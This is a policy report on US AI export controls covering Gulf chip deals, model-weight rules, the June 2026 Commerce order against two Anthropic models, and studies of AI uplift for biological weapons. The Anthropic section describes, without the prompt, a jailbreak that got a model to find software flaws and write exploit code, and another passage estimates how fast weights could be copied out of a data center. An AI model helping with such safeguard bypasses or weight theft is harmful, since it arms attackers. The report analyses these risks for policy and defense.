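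The change left every licence requirement on the control list in place, so an exporter of a controlled fermenter still needs either a licence or an exception that fits the sale. But the new A:5 status makes one such exception, STA, available for goods controlled for chemical and biological reasons. Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies can now receive some of these goods permanently without an individual licence. G42 and Core42 cannot, because BIS approved them only for advanced computing items. STA also excludes some goods, including those controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

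BIS also lifted several restrictions on exports for missile and drone programs in the UAE, which had applied because of the country's place in D:4. It did not lift the ban on knowingly supplying a chemical or biological weapons program without a licence, and it said that being on the approved list does not override controls on dangerous end uses.

The rule therefore eased trade in goods relevant to chemical and biological weapons without removing the controls. BIS justified this by citing the defense partnership and the UAE's system for controlling sensitive trade, which covers chemical and biological items. It did not publish an assessment of how the change would affect weapons risks. The UAE joined A:5 without joining the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods.

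The UAE's exit from D:3 in July did not change G42's access to chips, which came through the approved list. It also did not change the safeguards on AI models, including how chatbots answer questions about nerve agents.

### What the November rule changed

The July arrangement had a weak legal basis because, for the most powerful chips, BIS was relying on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had chosen to enforce only in certain places. The November rule abolished that requirement and restored the older one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explain, but the UAE was no longer in any of those groups. BIS therefore added a separate requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight. This mostly preserved the July terms for G42 and the eight American companies.

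The UAE's terms are now stricter than Malaysia's in one respect, because an American company that is not on the list must first get approval or a licence. In Malaysia, any American-owned company is exempt from the licence requirement if its supplier reports the shipments.

The larger change is the control on remote access. BIS put it in the part of the regulations that covers dangerous end uses, and under the earlier July rule, approved status does not override that part. Even G42 and Microsoft would therefore need authorization to give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in the UAE. That threshold is about 0.6% of the capacity of a site with 35,000 GB300s.

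### MGX and the conflict-of-interest dispute

The sentence about MGX caused most of the controversy in July. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, which invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which is affiliated with the Trump family. This gave the new currency a major source of business, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

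An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, also invested directly in World Liberty, buying 49% of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the parties signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Trump had made $263 million from the deal, citing his financial disclosure. She called the July rule corrupt and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether the investment had influenced decisions on chips and arms.

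The Commerce Department said it had upgraded the UAE because of the defense partnership and Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. On Trump's businesses more generally, the White House has said that his children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest.

CNBC correctly noted that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty deals influenced the decision, though a published regulation would be unlikely to include such evidence. The defense explanation has some independent support, since the Biden administration made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. But it explains the country's new status better than it explains why BIS promised favorable treatment to one investment company. The word "involving" is also broad, and could cover projects that MGX finances and others operate.

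The timing of the investments gives Congress good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the administration adopted the policy in return for them. Saudi Arabia received the same licence for 35,000 chips in 2025, which suggests that the administration wanted to sell to the Gulf regardless of the investments. Commerce's internal records on who proposed the MGX sentence and what career officials advised would be much better evidence.

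### Qatar

The Commerce Department's agreement with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026, covers exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for data centers that American companies operate. The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars and connected the deal to an economic partnership that Trump had announced in Qatar in May 2025.

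WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) notes that Qatar's allowance is larger than the 35,000 chips that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were each allowed to buy in 2025. The comparison overstates how favored Qatar is, because the 2025 figures covered only G42 and Humain, while two-thirds of Qatar's allowance is for American operators. The UAE has also since obtained an exemption with no fixed limit for its approved buyers. Still, QAI's own share is almost three times what Humain received.

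If all 300,000 chips were B300s, they would amount to about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. The figure could be higher, because the department limited the number of chips without naming a model, and buyers may choose more powerful ones by 2028.

The agreement lets Qatar import 300,000 chips over two years, but Qatar may not be able to use them all that soon. At 2 kilowatts each, they need about 600 megawatts. The entire Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. The agreement does not provide the buildings, electricity or customers Qatar needs to use the chips.

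Having an American company operate the 200,000 chips is a useful safeguard because the company has employees on site, controls its customers' accounts and risks penalties in the United States if it breaks the rules. But it cannot fully protect the site from the host government, which controls the land and the power supply. For QAI's 100,000 chips, BIS must rely more on QAI's own checks and on being able to withhold later shipments.

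### Security terms compared

| Term | Microsoft in the UAE, 2024 | G42 and Humain, 2025 | UAE approved list, July 2026 | Qatar, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | No personnel from arms-embargoed countries or on the Entity List | Details not public | No site rules in the regulation | Required; details not public |
| Remote access | People in China and staff of Chinese organizations barred | Details not public | No separate limit in the regulation | Required; details not public |
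| Customer checks | Promised, with Chinese firms barred from training models | Details not public | No separate checks in the regulation | Required; details not public |
| Chinese equipment | G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware | Details not public | No ban in the regulation | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Monitoring | Microsoft operated the licensed site | Companies must report to Commerce | BIS officer in the UAE; records required for STA | Continuing checks by BIS |

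The general limit on remote access by Chinese companies has also applied to all these data centers since November. The 2024 terms look strictest partly because more of them became public. Commerce calls Qatar's requirements "rigorous" and says they resemble earlier Gulf deals, but outsiders cannot judge them without knowing, for example, whether inspectors may arrive unannounced or how the operator must identify a customer's owners.

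An ordinary licence can attach conditions to a particular shipment, while the July rule's approved list mostly relies on BIS having chosen trustworthy recipients. The May 2025 agreement with the UAE may also impose security obligations on G42 that the regulation does not list.

The largest gap in Washington's disclosures concerns Chinese equipment. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and the Qatar announcement does not mention Chinese suppliers. A Chinese network switch in an AI data center does not necessarily give Beijing access to the chips or the models. But if Washington required G42 to give up Huawei hardware for security reasons, it should be able to say whether Humain and QAI must do the same.

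Licences are easier to adjust than a country's place in the regulations. Park describes Saudi Arabia's access as potentially "ephemeral" because Washington can revoke a licence for a particular product or user. The UAE's status is firmer, but BIS issued the July rule without first asking for public comment and could probably reverse it in the same way.

### Strikes on data centers

Most of these security terms deal with theft and unauthorized use, but data centers can also be physically attacked. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, attacks hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the company's data center zones there. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that if one fails, customers can keep working in another. This works well for fires and power failures but less well when an enemy attacks several sites at once.

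In September Amazon said it could not restore access to data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Copies in another country would have protected those customers, but banks and governments often want sensitive data to stay in the country, which is one of the main reasons for building data centers in the Gulf.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain, which they accused of supplying intelligence to American forces, according to EnterpriseAM. Whether or not the accusation was true, it suggests that American ownership can make a commercial building a target. American operators are preferable for preventing diversion, but they may attract attacks. A Gulf government could increase the risk further by using the same data centers for its armed forces.

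Physical protection costs little compared with the chips. Consultants told Forbes that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, and that advanced security can take up to 5% of construction costs. These barriers can't stop missiles, which requires air defense from the host government and its allies.

Companies are still building. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine had shown how to expand computing infrastructure under fire. But Ukraine's experience also supports the opposite lesson, because its government copied important data to servers abroad when Russia invaded in 2022.

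A large American cloud company can move a customer's work to another country relatively easily. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory points out that a state running its own data center has fewer places to move its work. One option is a "digital embassy", a data center abroad that stays under the owner's laws. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in Luxembourg this way, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. Marks expects the hardest part to be finding a host willing to accept machines it may not inspect. Washington asks nearly the opposite of data centers in the Gulf.

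## Controls on AI models, and the Anthropic order of June 2026

Chip smugglers have to buy every chip and get it past customs, but model weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under 40 minutes. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place.

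Lawyers disagree about whether foreign use of a hosted model counts as an export, since a bank in Jakarta can use one for years while the weights stay in Virginia. The US government has tried to control both weights and foreign use of hosted models. BIS put weights on the control list in January 2025 but never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two hosted models, then dropped the restriction after eighteen days.

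Encryption controls are a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight models. Closed models should be easier to control than encryption as long as their weights stay secret, because rebuilding a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, whereas a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published paper.

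### Control 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for rationing chips, also created the first export control on model weights, entry 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. A company with 30,000 H100s would therefore need about three months to reach the threshold:

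10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

By the same calculation, the training run DeepSeek reported for its V3 model came to about 4% of the threshold. The threshold was a concern only for the largest developers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and the bureau would refuse by default if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and eighteen close partner countries. The rule made an exception for American and partner-country companies that kept the weights in their own facilities abroad, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and met security conditions. Under this exception, OpenAI could have run its best model in its own Malaysian data center, but it would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian company. The rule also covered weights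 that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips, including modified versions of existing models.

Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. BIS also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. The control would have covered fewer closed models whenever somebody published a better open one, so a Chinese company could have freed American closed models of similar ability from control by releasing its own weights.

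The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which is a poor guide to specific dangers because a closed model could be average overall but unusually good at hacking or biology. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives an example in its preamble of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons by supplying protocols and troubleshooting. Such a model may need only a small fraction of 10^26 operations, in which case 4E091 would not have covered it.

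The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 along with the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight note. No entry on the control list now requires a licence for model weights as such. Commerce can still send a company an "is-informed" letter, for instance when an export may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security. It can also add a new entry, or use 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that category as a way to give all developers the same technical thresholds. These powers let officials act quickly against a company they are already worried about, but they do not oblige other companies to ask permission before sending weights abroad.

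### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved Fable 5's release.

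Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the call, citing administration officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Friday 12 June officials and Anthropic executives held several tense calls, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

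Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The order allowed American citizens and lawful permanent residents to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

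The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick offered no evidence of this risk and did not mention a jailbreak. The account of a jailbreak comes from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote about it on X the next day, and from Anthropic and unnamed officials. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) added a separate allegation that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the fullest version of the officials' complaints.

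| Claim | Who made it | Response or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter | No evidence in the letter |
| Anthropic refused to fix a jailbreak | Sacks, on X | A source close to Anthropic says it never refused |
| The jailbreak opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos | Fox Business, in its account of the officials' concerns | Anthropic says the technique exposed only abilities that weaker models also have |
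| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person, to Albergotti | Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks |
| Anthropic brushed off the first warnings | An unnamed source, to Fox Business | A source close to Anthropic says officials gave no details and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes |

The claim about Chinese access would best justify an export control, but it has the weakest support. Albergotti could not establish which organization had used Mythos or how it gained access.

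### From the talks to 1 July

Anthropic objected at once in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

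Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, after several days of virtual meetings. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

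On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again. Anthropic initially restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations, and was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

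Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises to the government, including earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick said he had withdrawn the controls after BIS evaluated the risk of diversion, but he did not say what had changed since 12 June. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

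### Was the order justified?

Officials had reason to take the danger seriously when a major investor in Anthropic reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking ability, and said that version had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. It had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A hosted model's answers cannot be recalled, so each day of investigation would have given attackers another day to use the reported technique.

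Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort," as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, though he wanted outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

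The published technical evidence favors Anthropic, although the company produced most of it. Amazon's researchers had used a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If these results are right, the technique gave a foreign intelligence service no ability it could not already get from a free model. A better technique might still have reached Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, and officials had about a day to judge that risk.

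The order was also badly matched to the danger. If Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, yet Lutnick restricted only foreigners. His order took away a British hospital's legal right to use the model but left an anonymous American hacker's intact. Export law may have been the quickest tool available, but it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor predictor of misuse. The shutdown did stop everyone from using the model, but Lutnick had not ordered it.

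### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The House members asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process the act requires. The second power is a BIS rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for invoking that rule, but says nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

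Both powers cover exports, but it is doubtful that a customer who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives an export. BIS's old advice on rented computing power extends to software, so giving foreigners remote use of a program is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Similarly, showing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States can count as an export to their home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

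Commerce's best reply is that a user can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This comparison weakens Commerce's argument but does not refute it, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

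Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so answers such as instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That could support a control on those answers, but it would hardly justify cutting off a Canadian lawyer who wants a contract summarized, unless the model's filters were too unreliable to separate controlled answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis strongest for controlling the weights themselves. However, a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users and would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

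Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every legal authority that could support it, according to War on the Rocks. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had much less reason to decide whether the order was lawful. The Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill on remote access to chips, might give Commerce firmer authority over hosted models, although much would depend on whether the models counted as controlled items.

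BIS's November rule avoids this problem because it licenses chip shipments, which are certainly exports, whereas running a model in Virginia involves no shipment.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The government got OpenAI to limit a release without using export law. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The company said the government had requested this and called it a "short-term step" toward wider release. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

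Because OpenAI agreed to the request, there was no order for a customer to challenge in court. The limits also applied to Americans, which fits a concern about misuse better than a ban on foreigners does. But the result for foreign buyers was much the same, because Washington influenced who could use the model and did not publish its criteria.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the framework exempted open-weight models as of August, though officials told AI companies that they were considering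 adding them. Under that exemption, the most capable closed American models face a review that a Chinese company publishing its weights does not. Because the framework is unpublished, a foreign ministry planning its purchases cannot read the conditions under which the next American model will become available.

### Can foreign customers rely on American models?

The French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the AI Exports Program was "no longer relevant" to American decision makers. The Axios article, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), also quotes an unnamed industry source who said customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

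The interruption was long by commercial standards. Cloud contracts commonly promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, or about 5% of a year. Customers could switch to older Anthropic models in the meantime, so most lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. That difference matters more to people defending computer networks, who may face attackers with equally capable tools, than to a health ministry that uses a chatbot to schedule appointments.

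Several commentators predict that customers will leave American AI providers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Days after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Investors may have expected customers to switch to Chinese AI, or they may only have liked the model. Cancellations of American contracts by governments or large companies would be much stronger evidence that customers are leaving, but so far there is little sign of them.

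However, Malaysia promised its extra AI subscriptions only months after the shutdown, even though Washington could restrict a service such as ChatGPT as abruptly as it had restricted Fable 5. Subscriptions are cheap and easy to cancel, so this is weak evidence of what Malaysia would accept for its most sensitive work.

One lobbyist told Axios that the order could be a one-off. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that, whether or not the order was proportionate, nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. That is probably right about Washington's motives, but a hospital that loses access to a model suffers the same harm even if its government was not the target.

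Satellite navigation suggests that allies may seek alternatives to American technology even without a hostile act. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think trust may be a bigger problem for AI, because private companies control the models and answer to their shareholders and creditors as well as their government. Building a rival to the best models is also harder, since a navigation satellite can serve for years while a leading model soon falls behind.

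Buyers could also lose access to new Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing them. Buyers who had already downloaded a model's weights could keep using it, which is an advantage over a hosted model, but it would become outdated.

Washington could make American models easier to trust by publishing its criteria and giving allied governments notice. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Officials would need an exception for emergencies, and buyers would reasonably ask how often officials expected to use it.

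### American models in foreign data centers

Hosting a model in the buyer's country does not solve this problem, because Lutnick's order covered foreign persons wherever they were. A copy of Fable 5 running in Abu Dhabi for local customers would have gone offline too. Local hosting would have given those customers faster service and kept their data at home, but only having the weights would have made them independent of Washington.

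Local hosting also adds the risk that Carnegie's analysts described, that the host state could steal the weights. The state can inspect the building or demand access under its own laws, and someone with enough time alone with a server may be able to read the weights from memory or tamper with the hardware.

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs. The middle levels should stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, and then ordinary operations by capable intelligence services. The highest should withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states, and RAND thought developers could not yet reach it without government help. A company that serves its model from a country whose intelligence service might want the weights would need protection near the top of this scale, because the host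 country has advantages that a distant hacker lacks.

Suppliers can help protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the building. This is practical because the weights are enormous, while the model's answers are mostly short pieces of text. If the servers could send out only 100 megabits per second, copying 2.8 terabytes would take about two and a half days instead of 40 minutes, giving guards and monitoring software more time to notice. Suppliers can also keep the weights encrypted except inside the chips that use them, and require two people to approve any change to the servers. They need to guard the building as well, because a speed limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

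The Diffusion Rule would have made some protections mandatory. Companies using its exception for weights had to store them in facilities that met BIS's security guidelines, and BIS gave them until January 2026 to comply with the relevant parts. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before then, and the rule that replaced it in November has no equivalent condition for weights. Chip licences can still require physical security, as the agreement with Qatar does. But the approved American companies in the UAE and American-owned companies in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence. The monthly reports required in Malaysia won't show which models are stored in a data center or how well the operator protects them.

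## How AI bears on chemical and biological weapons

BIS and other American officials have cited chemical and biological weapons as a reason to control both chips and models. But a person can ask a chatbot about a virus without having a data center. The weight this danger should have in export decisions depends on uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm. Uplift may be very different for a lone amateur than for a government laboratory with trained staff.

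### Advisers and design tools

A general model such as ChatGPT or Claude can, like an expert adviser, explain methods, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. A biological or chemical design tool is narrower. Researchers train it on molecules, proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text, and it proposes new ones with the properties they want. Drug developers use both kinds of tool, and a weapons program would want them for much the same reasons.

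Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the design tools Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the researchers could test theirs quickly on bacteria in a dish. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparable way to find out which designs worked.

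Chip controls do little to limit such tools, because they need much less computing power than a leading chatbot. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six to estimate the training computation:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2% of the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. A Chinese company can use up to 758 H100s in a foreign data center before BIS's November rule applies. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could do the work in under three months.

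Neither kind of AI supplies materials, equipment or hands-on experience. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI is useful for research and planning, but that most of the remaining steps are physical and depend on the organism.

### What developers report about their newest models

The most recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

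In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model to complete a demanding research task within 16 hours. The two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and the other about rare-earth elements, were apparently harmless stand-ins. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

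However, none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were. Three weeks of desk work is also a small saving for a weapons program that takes years, though a program could save that time repeatedly. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants the company to say what score would have changed it.

The margin below the CB-2 threshold seems to be shrinking. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Both models had reached CB-1.

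Earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran two trials for the Mythos Preview card, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with doctorates who used AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that kept graders from calling them fully workable.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry since July 2025. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice cause severe harm. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro found the model's information occasionally usable, but generally too incomplete to help people with modest resources very much. Google has since released Gemini 4, so that finding may be out of date.

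These expert exercises are the best available evidence about state programs. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programs. Such a state already has laboratories and scientists, so it would gain most from better judgment or faster work, and a trial with students could not measure either.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

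The main evidence about novices comes from Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, it recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off.

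Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

Too few people finished to show that AI made no difference. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

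AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the people with AI finished about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

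Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description of it.

Unlike someone making a weapon, participants in the trial did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials secretly or join the tasks into one project. The low success rates therefore probably overstate what a lone amateur could do with the same models.

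### Why the participants failed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a cause for the result other than a lack of laboratory skill. Some commentators had taken the result as proof that such skill is the main barrier. The analysis drew on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and concentrated on the DNA task, which began with a choice of materials that involved no manual skill.

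Hong's team recorded 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as making the correct request, but many of them also requested extra pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen the right materials and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

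The models caused some of these errors by giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but no one has published one with these models.

Waiting for such evidence is risky when a release cannot be undone. In a personal post on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial proposes new trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each model (METR, 2026). The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Developers released four new leading models while it was under way. The proposal covers only cases where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. An exporter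 can do that with a hosted model but not with weights it has already handed over.

### Why test scores look more alarming

Tests done on a computer show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

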